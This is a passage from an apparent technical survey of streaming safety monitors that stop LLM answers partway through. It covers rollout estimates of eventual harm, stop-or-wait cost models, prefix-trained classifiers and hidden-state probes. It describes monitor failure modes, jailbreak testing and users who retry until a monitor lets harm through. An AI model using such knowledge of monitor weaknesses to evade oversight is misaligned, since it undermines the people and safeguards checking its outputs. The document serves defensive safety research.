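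Existing monitors' scores are often far from V even at a single check. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several guard models' scores on ten-token prefixes with direct estimates of the probability of an unsafe finish. On one set of prompts answered by Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.40 for Llama Guard 3, 0.12 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.014 for the paper's own monitor, also called ProbGuard. The typical errors were therefore about 0.63, 0.34 and 0.12. The comparison favors ProbGuard because it learned from estimates of exactly this kind. Llama Guard was built to judge complete texts and Qwen3Guard-Stream to recognize harm already present, so much of the gap may come from the difference between detecting harm and predicting it.

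The position of the check also matters. According to *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), scoring models built for whole answers remain accurate on segments that are complete in meaning, where their scores approximate the value function. This favors checking at the ends of sentences. However, this accuracy doesn't make the score a martingale or make early rejection safe in the strict sense of the previous section, where a monitor rejects only prefixes that no continuation could rescue. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that learned value models generally don't guarantee such safety either.

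### Estimating V with rollouts

In principle, one could compute V(t) exactly by listing every continuation and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum and explains why nobody can calculate it. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step, the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

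They compute only part of the probability of eventual harm. At each prefix they keep the most likely tokens, enough to cover a chosen share of the probability but never more than a fixed number, and count everything else as "unknown". The harmful probability they find is a lower bound on the true one if the judge is right. The unknown part grows quickly. Keeping 95% of the probability at every step guarantees coverage of only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, after 50 tokens.

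Even the partial sum can be informative. Kapoor and colleagues gave four models 100 harmful requests, and all four refused every one when they always took the most likely token. The harmful probability found in the tree was 0.004 for two of the models and 0.211 for a third, so one refusal is poor evidence that V(0) is small.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that expands the branches most likely to lead to harm. When a partial text is already harmful, the search adds the branch's whole probability to the lower bound and stops expanding that branch. This is correct for a home address, but for the bleach answer it would count a useful warning as harm.

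The more common method is to sample. From the prefix, the model generates N continuations, called rollouts, a judge marks each finished answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and the average estimates V:

$$\hat V(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}$$

If V = 0.1, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so estimates between 0.04 and 0.16 are unsurprising. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Huang and colleagues compared smaller samples with a reference of 128 rollouts. With 8 rollouts, the typical error was 0.10 and 5.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions differed from those based on the reference. With 16 rollouts, the error was 0.07 and 3.6% of decisions differed, and with 64, the error was 0.03 and 0.8% differed. The true errors are somewhat larger because the reference is itself a sample.

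Running rollouts while a model answers a user would take a very large amount of compute. Suppose an answer has 15 sentences of 20 tokens each, and the service runs 100 rollouts to the end of the answer after each of the first 14 sentences. The rollouts would total 210,000 tokens for a 300-token answer. Developers therefore mostly run rollouts in advance, to make training labels for a classifier that takes less compute to run.

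Sampling noise also brings back the problem of repeated checks. Suppose V stays at 0.1 for 14 checks, each with 16 fresh rollouts, and the monitor stops at any estimate above 0.2, which takes at least four harmful rollouts. The chance of that is about 7% at each check, but the chance that it happens at least once in 14 checks is about 63%. The monitor would therefore stop most of these answers because of noise, even though its estimates are right on average.

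More rollouts reduce the noise in the estimate of V but not the judge's errors. The judge that Huang and colleagues trained caught 94.4% of the answers labeled unsafe in one dataset and flagged 5.8% of those labeled safe. If the true V were 0.04, its verdicts would average 0.04 × 0.944 + 0.96 × 0.058, or about 0.09, however many rollouts it read. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the safe answers in the same test, which would turn a true V of 0.04 into an estimate of 0.44. GPT-5 may have applied a stricter standard than the people who labeled the dataset, but then the two judges define different V's.

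V also depends on which model continues the text. Kavumba and colleagues trained versions of their monitor on rollouts from different models. The version trained on rollouts from Llama 3 8B raised the alarm on time in 93.8% of harmful answers and stopped 5.2% of harmless ones. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. Their main version mixes rollouts from four models, which makes it more portable, but its target is no longer the V of any one model. Even for a single model, V depends on the rollout settings. Huang and colleagues cut their rollouts off after 512 tokens, so harm that would appear later doesn't count.

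### What stopping costs, and what waiting costs

A probability doesn't settle whether to stop. Let C be the cost of cutting off an answer that would have been harmless, and H the harm done by a harmful answer that runs to its end. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − V)C, since it costs nothing if the answer was going to be harmful. Letting the answer finish has an expected cost of VH. Stopping is cheaper when

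$$V>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

With C = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is 0.2. If V = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 from stopping and 1.6 from letting the answer finish, so this rule stops the generation.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a threshold of the same form, mostly for mathematics. Their rule gives up on an answer when its probability of success falls below a fixed reward for giving up. In the example, that reward corresponds to H/(C + H), or 0.8. They prove that, with the true value function, this rule never does worse than letting every answer finish or using the same threshold to decide from the prompt alone.

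But the simple comparison leaves out a third option, which is to generate a little more and decide then. Suppose the next chunk will reveal for certain whether the answer is harmful. If it is, the monitor stops, and the only cost is the harm that this one chunk has released. If it isn't, the answer continues and nothing is lost. With V = 0.4, C = 1 and H = 4:

| Harm released by the next chunk, if the answer is harmful | Stop now | Wait one chunk, then decide | Never stop |
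|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 1.6 |

Waiting is best in the first row, even though V is twice the simple threshold, and stopping is best in the second. If h is the harm in the next chunk, stopping beats waiting when V > C/(C + h), so the threshold is 0.5 for h = 1 and 0.25 for h = 3. The simple threshold of 0.2 is right when the next chunk would release all the harm.

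Most chunks reveal only part of the truth, so waiting can lead to more waiting. Let K(t) be the lowest expected future cost that any stopping rule can achieve from the present prefix. Then

$$K(t)=\min\Big\{(1-V(t))\,C,\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[h(t+1)+K(t+1)\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_t\big]\Big\}$$

where h(t+1) is the harm that the next chunk releases, and K is zero once the answer has ended. The first term is the cost of stopping now, and the second is the cost of producing one more chunk and acting as well as possible afterwards. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions in sequence, and one solves it backward from the end. It belongs to the theory of optimal stopping. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) uses an equation of this type to decide when a model should stop revising its own code, and notes that the problem reduces to Eugene Dynkin's classical one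 when another round costs nothing.

The recursive rule can outperform every fixed threshold by a wide margin. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) proves this for a reasoning model that is penalized for each token. For any factor, however large, there is a case where the optimal rule's reward exceeds the best fixed threshold's by more than that factor, even though the monitor knows exactly how likely the current answer is to be correct. These are worst cases, and they don't show how much a threshold loses on ordinary text. The loss arises because two prefixes with the same score can require different decisions if one of them is about to become much clearer, and this applies to harm as well.

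Davidov and colleagues find the same effect in their own comparison. Their threshold can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed position, because some answers recover in the meantime. They call the difference the "option value of waiting". They prove that their threshold is the best possible rule when the underlying model is already optimal, but that condition removes the reason to wait. An optimal model would choose only tokens that keep its chance of success at the maximum, so the chance would never change and there would be nothing to learn by waiting. A chatbot samples its tokens at random, so its chance of success can change as it writes.

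The turning answer shows how much waiting can reduce the expected loss. After the model samples "if" at token 61, V is 0.85, so stopping at once has an expected loss of 0.15. No usable step appears before token 91. Suppose that by token 90 the model has either announced its help, which puts V at 0.98, or turned away from it, which puts V at 0. For the average to stay at 0.85, the announcement must have a probability of 0.87. Waiting until token 90 and stopping only if the model has announced its help has an expected loss of 0.87 × 0.02, or about 0.02. This calculation assumes that no branch reaches a usable step early. A real monitor can't rely on this, so it would have to check every few tokens or withhold new tokens until it had checked them.

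Deciding when to stop therefore requires both quantities from the start of this section. V measures how likely harm is, and h depends on whether the harmful part is about to begin.

### When harm doesn't add up

The cost model treats harm as a sum over chunks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measures harm similarly in its tests of Anthropic's safeguards against requests about weapons. A grader gives an answer one point for each expected technical detail, and one example in the paper gets 6 of 12 points. If harm is additive, that answer does half the harm of a complete one.

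But they also argue that a person without expertise gains significantly only from help that is reliable, highly detailed and available for the great majority of the steps. If so, the last few details may help that person far more than the first six. A home address is different again, because a single line causes all the harm.

The way harm is spread across the chunks can change the decision by itself. Suppose again that V = 0.4, C = 1 and H = 4, with four chunks to come, and that the first chunk reveals whether the output is harmful. If each chunk carries a quarter of the harm, waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 and is better than stopping. If the first chunk carries all of it, the expected loss from waiting is 1.6 and the monitor should stop. If all the harm is in the last chunk, waiting adds no expected loss.

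One incident suggests that a short stretch of output can matter a lot. In tests that Sharma and colleagues ran, an error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a field, until the researchers traced the result to this error.

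The calculation should exclude harm that the user has already seen. Once the turning answer has listed its last step, V is 1, but if only a polite closing sentence remains, stopping prevents nothing. A monitor that relies on V alone can't distinguish this from the moment before the first step. The rule needs the expected harm still to come, which should also replace H in the simple threshold once an answer is under way.

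Davidov and colleagues tested their threshold on toxic language, using a Qwen model and prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers. When the monitor stopped 30% of the answers, none of the remaining ones were toxic, while the best alternative had to stop 60% to achieve the same result. This is good evidence that the monitor's score ranks answers well. But the test measured toxicity only in answers that ran to the end, so it did not count toxic words shown before a stop.

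### Unknown costs and persistent users

Nobody knows C and H precisely, and the threshold is sensitive to their ratio. With C = 1, the threshold is 0.71 for H = 0.4, 0.2 for H = 4 and 0.024 for H = 40. When H = 40, 16 rollouts are too few to decide whether to stop, since a single harmful one gives an estimate of 0.06, which is already above the threshold.

A provider can choose the share of answers it is willing to stop and set the threshold to match, without stating how it weighs a harmful answer against a harmless one cut short. Davidov and colleagues do this in most of their experiments. Only the ranking of the scores then matters, so a badly calibrated score does no damage if it puts the answers in the right order. But the threshold still contains an implicit judgement about how bad each error is. Someone who stops at V = 0.5 under the simple rule is treating a harmful answer as no worse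 than a harmless one cut short, which would be hard to justify for weapons instructions.

C is not constant either. Davidov and colleagues name their fixed reward for giving up as a limitation, because a nearly finished answer may be worth completing even at moderate confidence. Stopping can also do harm. Stopping the bleach answer after its first sentence leaves only the myth on the screen, so C includes the harm of that fragment.

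The model also covers only a single answer, but users can try again. If V(0) = 0.04 and a user asks for the same answer ten times with no monitor, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Users can also reword the prompt. The definitions of Kapoor and colleagues imply that the highest probability of harm among the prompts tried cannot fall as users try more of them. The martingale bound still holds for each new prompt, but it provides no limit once V(0) exceeds c.

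Retries reduce both the harm that a stop prevents and the loss to harmless users who are stopped by mistake. If half the people whom the monitor stops get the harmful answer on a later attempt, a stop prevents only 2 of the 4 units of harm, and the simple threshold rises from 0.2 to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If half the harmless users also get their answer on the next attempt, C, the loss from a mistaken stop, falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold returns to 0.2.

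The two groups probably don't persist equally. If nine in ten of the harmful users eventually succeed, a stop prevents 0.4 units of harm and the threshold rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.56. The rule then stops the most determined users less often, which is perverse. A service would do better to use what it learned from one attempt when judging the next.

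## Training a classifier to judge unfinished text

Most monitors score every prefix with a classifier trained on labeled examples. These are usually complete answers, each with a single label, harmful or harmless. The simplest approach is to train on those answers and then run the classifier on whatever the model has written so far. Li and colleagues name two open-source safety toolkits that do this, LLM Guard and Guardrails.

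To measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses, they trained four models on complete answers, then tested each one on complete answers and on prefixes that grew token by token. Macro F1 scores are out of 100.

| Model (parameters) | Macro F1, complete answers | Macro F1, prefixes | False-alarm rate, complete answers | False-alarm rate, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion) | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
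| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

In Li and colleagues' results, false alarms are a bigger problem for such a classifier than stopping harmful answers late. The researchers had expected late stops because the classifier judges longer texts better. Given prefixes, the largest model catches 98.4% of harmful answers, compared with 92.3% when given complete ones, but it also stops over a third of harmless answers.

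There are two likely causes. The classifier treats each prefix as a finished text, so it would judge the bleach answer after its first sentence, when only the myth has appeared. It also judges a long answer hundreds of times instead of once, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Some of the gap may come from the test. The researchers tried score thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and required between one and ten high-scoring tokens before an alarm. The strictest combination worked best for the two larger models, so an even stricter one might have done better. The 7-billion-parameter model is also worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on complete answers, which suggests its training went badly. The 10-point loss for the smaller of these two models is probably a fairer estimate than the 14-point loss for the larger.

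Running a full-answer classifier repeatedly is also slow. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, timed one that reread the whole text after every 32 new tokens. On that schedule, the classifier reads 1,740 tokens to check a 300-token answer. A classifier built for streaming keeps its earlier computations, so it reads each token only once.

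### One label for the whole answer

A classifier can learn to judge prefixes if it is trained on them, but then each prefix needs a label. Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the complete answer. Their system, which Anthropic published in January 2025, has one classifier that reads the prompt and another that reads the output at every token. A language model wrote most of the training examples from a "constitution", a list of forbidden topics (such as acquiring restricted chemicals) and permitted ones (such as the properties of household chemicals).

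The output classifier is itself a language model with an extra layer, the value head, which converts the model's internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_t),\qquad \ell(y,p)=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where T is the length of the answer, y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the prediction after t tokens. The first term rewards the model for still predicting the next word well, which keeps it from drifting too far from what it already knew. The factor λ sets how much that counts.

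The word "Taking" at the start of the turning answer is labeled harmful, but the same opening also occurs in harmless answers. If n training answers share a prefix and m of them are harmful, the loss on that prefix is smallest when the classifier outputs p = m/n. For example, if ten answers begin with the 60 tokens about shop tags and one of them turns harmful, the best score is 0.1. In the ideal case, the classifier therefore learns V, the probability of eventual harm, for the mix of answers in its training data.

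Kavumba and colleagues object that this method marks generic openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful answer. With enough data such errors average out, so the labels are noisy rather than biased. But few long prefixes occur more than once, so the classifier has to average over similar prefixes instead.

A classifier also overestimates the chance of harm when harmful answers are more common in its training data than in live use. Suppose half the training answers are harmful, but only 4% of live answers are. If harmful answers look alike in both sets, and so do harmless ones, the classifier's odds of harm are 24 times too high for live use. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training but only 0.375 to 1 in live use, a probability of 0.27. A provider can allow for this by setting the threshold on realistic traffic. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that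 caught as many jailbreaks as possible while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They set looser limits on two other sets of prompts.

They also had to choose what p_t should be. In per-token prediction, it is simply the score s_t at token t. In cumulative-maximum prediction, it is the highest score so far:

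$$p_t=\max_{i\le t}s_i$$

The cumulative maximum matches how the service uses the classifier, because a lower score later can't undo a stop. Take a harmless answer of four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. Per-token prediction gives a loss of 1.9. With the cumulative maximum, the predictions are 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss is 3.7. The early spike counts three times in the loss instead of once, so training penalizes it more heavily.

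A score that can never fall also can't follow V when V drops. At token 60 of the text about shop tags, V is 0.10, and it drops to 0.01 if the next word is "the". To limit its loss on the educational answer, the classifier has to keep its score at token 60 below 0.10. This kind of training therefore favors waiting for stronger evidence.

Training on the cumulative maximum can make learning unstable because only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal. Sharma and colleagues started with per-token prediction and shifted gradually to the cumulative maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

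In a separate comparison, classifiers that gave their verdict as the next word after the text were more accurate than classifiers with a value head, though the difference was smaller for outputs than for prompts. The researchers suspect that predicting a word is closer to what a language model already does, and that the value head, which is a new layer, overfits. They still used the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler to build.

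Outside testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. A later version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which would make it unusable. The later version, which covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, but only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a more general exam.

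The researchers also estimated from token prices that the two classifiers add 23.7% to computing costs, but this figure is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring output. The conversations they used averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The classifiers are the same size, so the output classifier, which reads about 3% of the tokens, accounts for less than one percentage point of the 23.7%.

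Finally, they checked whether the output classifier stopped answers before harmful text appeared. They cut each answer at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge what remained. Of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 (1.17%) had produced harmful text by that point. The prompt classifier had blocked some of the 10,000 before any output appeared, so late stops must be a larger share of the answers that the output classifier stopped.

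### Labels for individual words

If a label for the whole answer is too coarse, researchers can label individual words. Li and colleagues did this in FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers. They had a language model split each answer into sentences and mark the harmful ones, then discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. In each remaining harmful sentence, they used a program that identifies parts of speech to find the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. They labeled those words harmful and everything else harmless.

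The turning answer shows how crude this labeling is. Its announcement begins "if you have already made up your mind, here is how to get the tag off at home". An example in the labeling model's instructions marks a sentence that announces steps as harmful, so this one would probably be marked harmful too. "Mind", "tag" and "home" would then count as harmful words and "how" as a harmless one, though none of them is harmful alone. The label on "mind" also depends on the rest of the sentence, which the monitor hasn't read when it reaches that word, so the classifier has to learn to predict what follows, up to a sentence ahead.

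The researchers tried two other ways to label harmful words. One marked words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart did. The other marked words that GPT-4o-mini deleted when told to make the answer harmless. A 1.5-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.9 with the part-of-speech labels, 92.8 with the deletions and 89.9 with the differences in probability. The scores are for verdicts on whole answers, so they don't show that the part-of-speech method marks the right words.

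The streaming content monitor trained on these labels has two scorers that share one language model. A token scorer gives each token a score, and a holistic scorer uses the model's state at the last token to judge the complete answer. The loss has three parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{tok}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{hol}}+\beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

L_tok measures errors on tokens, L_hol measures errors on whole answers, and α and β are weights. L_logic enforces the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. With c_hol for the holistic score and c_max for the highest token score, it is

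$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\ln\big(1-c_{\text{hol}}+c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{max}}\big)$$

If the holistic score is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, L_logic is −ln 0.28, or 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, L_logic falls to 0.09. When the holistic score is 0, L_logic is 0 however high the token scores are, so L_tok has to discourage false alarms on harmless answers. Without L_logic, the 7-billion-parameter monitor's recall on harmful answers falls from 97.2% to 92.4%, while its precision rises from 97.1% to 99.0%.

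After training, the holistic scorer is no longer needed. The monitor counts tokens whose scores reach a threshold θ and stops the answer at the k-th one:

$$\text{stop at the first } t \text{ for which } \#\{i\le t : s_i\ge\theta\}\ge k$$

The flagged tokens can be anywhere in the answer. As k rises from 1 to 10, precision climbs from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall drops from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for filtering what children see and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions matter more.

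With k = 4 and θ = 0.7, the 7-billion-parameter monitor has a macro F1 of 97.5 and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. The full-answer classifier of the same size has a macro F1 of 78.6 and a false-alarm rate of 36.8% when run on prefixes. The monitor stops harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. It also beats the 7-billion classifier run on complete answers (97.5 against 92.8), but this gain is less impressive than it looks because the classifier performs poorly at this size. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the monitor comes within 0.3 points of the classifier run on complete answers but doesn't beat it.

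### Finding the first unsafe token

Zhao and colleagues trained their guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on answers labeled according to where harm begins. Every token before that point is labeled "safe", and every token from it onward gets the label of the whole answer, whether or not that token is itself harmful. The whole answer is labeled either "unsafe" or "controversial", which means that some services would allow the content and others wouldn't.

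People rarely agree on the exact token where harm begins, so the researchers located it automatically. Several language models complete every prefix of a harmful answer, and a full-answer guard judges each completion. A prefix passes this test if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed well with human labels in pilot tests.

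Rollouts alone can put the onset too early, since a model may be likely to write harmful text before it has written any. A large language model therefore reads each prefix for which the rollouts indicated harm and judges whether the text so far is harmful, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both tests indicate harm.

In the turning answer, the prefix at token 60 fails the rollout test because only about 10% of its continuations are harmful. The prefix at token 90 passes, with 98% of its continuations harmful, but it contains only an announcement, so the judge may well call it safe. Both tests should agree once the first step is complete at token 110. The label therefore switches to "unsafe" during the first step, up to 20 tokens after the onset at token 91.

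The guard adds small classification layers to a language model, as Sharma and colleagues did with the value head, and produces a verdict at every token. It flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, so that one stray verdict doesn't stop the answer.

This two-token rule suits the training labels, which mark every token after the onset as unsafe, including "the" and "of". The guard's unsafe verdicts should therefore come in long runs. In FineHarm, harmful words alternate with function words labeled harmless, so a monitor trained on it does better to count all flags, even when they aren't consecutive.

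The two rules also behave differently on long answers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, at random. In a harmless answer of 300 tokens, the chance of four flags in total is about 0.03%, and so is the chance of two in a row. In an answer of 3,000 tokens, the chance of two in a row rises to 0.3%, but the chance of four in total rises to 35%. Harmless answers in FineHarm average about 216 words, so the monitor's low false-alarm rate may not hold for much longer answers.

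The two-token rule is weaker in practice because the classifier's mistakes cluster. A word like "overdose" can raise the score for several tokens in a row, and requiring two consecutive flags then offers little protection.

Zhao and colleagues compared the streaming guard with a version that reads the complete answer and writes out its verdict. The table gives the average F1 over seven sets of English answers.

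| Size (parameters) | Complete answer | Streaming | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.8 |

Both guards can treat controversial content as safe or as unsafe, and the averages use whichever setting did better on each test set. A real service would have to pick one setting in advance. Missing context can't explain all of the loss, because the streaming guard also replaces a written verdict with a classification layer, and Sharma and colleagues found that such a change reduces accuracy by itself.

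To test the timing, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. This is weak evidence of precise timing, because the harmful sentence usually comes first in these answers, which Kavumba and colleagues also used. A rule that flagged every answer at its second token would score about 91% on this measure, but it would also stop every harmless answer.

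### Foreseeing harm and recognizing it

A classifier that learns from whole-answer labels has to forecast, while one that learns from onsets has to recognize harm that is already there. Kavumba and colleagues keep Qwen's rollouts but drop the judge, so their target for a prefix is just the average harmfulness of its continuations. The turning answer would get these labels:

| Turning answer up to | Whole-answer label | FineHarm, label of the latest word | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Rollouts alone |
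|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 60 ("However,") | harmful | harmless | safe | 0.10 |
| Token 90 (help announced) | harmful | harmful, if a content word | probably safe | 0.98 |
| Token 110 (first step complete) | harmful | harmful, if a content word | unsafe | 1 |

The whole-answer label and the rollout average estimate the same quantity, V, because a training answer is in effect a single rollout from each of its prefixes. When V is 0.1, one such label has a standard deviation of 0.3, while an average over the 16 rollouts that Kavumba and colleagues use has one of 0.075. Averaging rollouts therefore reduces noise but takes much more computation. The two methods also predict the behavior of different models. Anthropic's harmful training answers came from a model trained to comply with any request, so a score learned from them reflects how such a model would continue, whereas a chatbot with safety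 training might stop complying partway through.

The Qwen labels are designed to require little prediction of later text. A guard trained on them should not raise an alarm at token 90, when stopping would still prevent all the harm, but it should also raise fewer alarms on answers that approach a dangerous subject and then avoid it. FineHarm's labels are in between, since they require the monitor to predict the end of a sentence but nothing beyond it.

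Kavumba and colleagues compared their forecasting monitor with a recognition monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, in their own tests. At 8 billion parameters, the forecasting monitor had an average F1 of 81.9 on six sets of answers, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It missed 4.9% of the 813 marked answers, against 7.9%, and raised about as many false alarms on harmless answers that resemble dangerous ones (4.5% against 4.6%). At the next size down, it again missed fewer harmful answers (4.8% against 6.3%) but raised more false alarms (6.0% against 4.9%), so part of its advantage there comes from stopping more readily. The two monitors also differ in their underlying models and training data. Harm nearly always appears in the first sentence of the 813 answers, so they do little to test forecasting.

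A better-controlled comparison kept the model fixed and changed only the method for turning rollouts into a label. When each prefix took the score of its most harmful rollout, the monitor stopped 95.1% of the 813 answers on time and wrongly stopped 6.8% of the harmless ones. The figures were 82.5% and 4.1% with the least harmful rollout, and 92.6% and 4.5% with the average. Label pessimism therefore affects both false alarms and timing, even before anyone sets a threshold.

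The classifier may not need a label on every token. Kavumba and colleagues labeled every position near the start of an answer and only every fourth or eighth one after that. Shortening the fully labeled opening from 64 tokens to 16 made almost no difference.

### Later tests

Anthropic didn't release the original Constitutional Classifiers, so other research teams couldn't include them in their comparisons. Some have tested the idea of whole-answer labels instead. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares several monitors that read a model's internal states, using the same data for each and changing only the training method. The researchers measured the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful token higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing.

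A monitor that applied the whole-answer label equally to every token scored 0.918 on answers that often open with harmless text. A reproduction of Anthropic's later method, from Constitutional Classifiers++, scored 0.953, and the team's method scored 0.960. The latter two methods give more weight to the tokens that already look most harmful, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer hardly counts. The equal-weight monitor corresponds to per-token prediction, so its lower score supports Sharma and colleagues' decision to move away from that approach during training.

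Qwen3Guard-Stream did worse on those answers, scoring 0.868 at 8 billion parameters and 0.890 at 4 billion, although its labels took far more work to make. It seems to have difficulty with long harmless openings. On FineHarm, where harm tends to come earlier, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.955, slightly above the equal-weight monitor's 0.947. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the guard had different training data and no access to the other model's internal states.

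The same report criticizes FineHarm. The team inspected its labels by hand and found substantial noise, which it attributes partly to harm usually lying in a combination of words. The dataset may also be easy, since Qwen3Guard-Stream, which another team built with its own training data, ranked a harmful answer from FineHarm above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The streaming content monitor's macro F1 of 97.5 on FineHarm is therefore weaker evidence for the monitor than it first appears.

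Other researchers have tried to do without word-level labels. *Kelp* (2025) criticizes the monitor's dependence on them and notes that FineHarm's answers come from several models rather than the one being protected. It also mistakenly calls the monitor a linear probe, which is a small classifier attached to an existing model. Li and colleagues retrained every parameter of a separate model, so a service that uses their monitor has to run a second language model alongside the first. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs neither token labels nor training.

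Wang and colleagues argue that streaming guards often refuse sensitive but harmless content and weaken under jailbreak attacks. *Run One, Get Two* (November 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 marked answers. When it could wrongly stop at most 5% of harmless answers, it caught 84.7% of the harmful ones. In Kavumba and colleagues' tests, it had caught 89% to 94% of the same answers at its default settings, depending on its size and strictness.

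A tighter limit also slowed it down, with the median delay rising from 7 tokens at a 5% limit to 17 tokens at 1%. The paper's own monitor, which needs only a single flag, had delays of 5 and 8.3 tokens. The two-token rule may explain part of the difference.

Which guard does better depends heavily on the test. With the 5% limit, Ant Group's monitor caught 71.8% of the 813 answers, far fewer than Qwen3Guard-Stream. On the answers with harmless openings, it ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Qwen's guard. The Qwen team built the first test and Ant Group built the second. In the second test, the model that marked where the harm began had also labeled Ant Group's training data.

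## Reading risk from a model's internal states

The streaming content monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream are separate language models, so a service that uses one has to process every answer twice. A monitor can instead reuse the internal states that the chatbot already computes as it generates the answer.

### What a probe can see

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, its hidden state, which depends on that token and all the text before it. The last layer's hidden state sets the probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something else from hidden states, such as whether the text is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h_t by a learned weight and adds up the results:

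$$z_t=w\cdot h_t+b,\qquad s_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

The sum z_t, called the logit, can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the chatbot unchanged.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. Several probes can share the same hidden states. The probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* scores every token for both unsafe content and hallucination (made-up facts).

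Only whoever runs the model can make this saving, because a company that uses a model through an API receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but no hidden states. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on because, as Huang and colleagues point out, each model has its own internal representation.

A probe on a model's hidden states may estimate V, the probability of eventual harm, more accurately than a guard that reads only the text, because the hidden states determine the probabilities of the model's next token. At "However," for example, the hidden state already gives "if" a probability of 0.1, which a guard with different weights can only estimate. But hidden states don't contain the results of later random draws. At token 60, the answer about shop tags that stays educational and the one that later turns harmful have the same text and therefore the same hidden states,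 so a probe gives both the same score.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that a model's hidden states add no information for a monitor that has the text and unlimited power to analyze it, because the model computes those states from the text. Real monitors have limited data and computation, so a probe may still help them.

### Tracking risk with labels for whole answers

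*Kelp*, from researchers at Alibaba, gives the probe a memory of how risk has developed. At each token, it compresses the hidden state from an intermediate layer and combines it with the old memory s_{t−1} to propose a new one, ŝ_t. It then mixes the two:

$$s_t=(1-g_t)\odot s_{t-1}+g_t\odot\hat s_t$$

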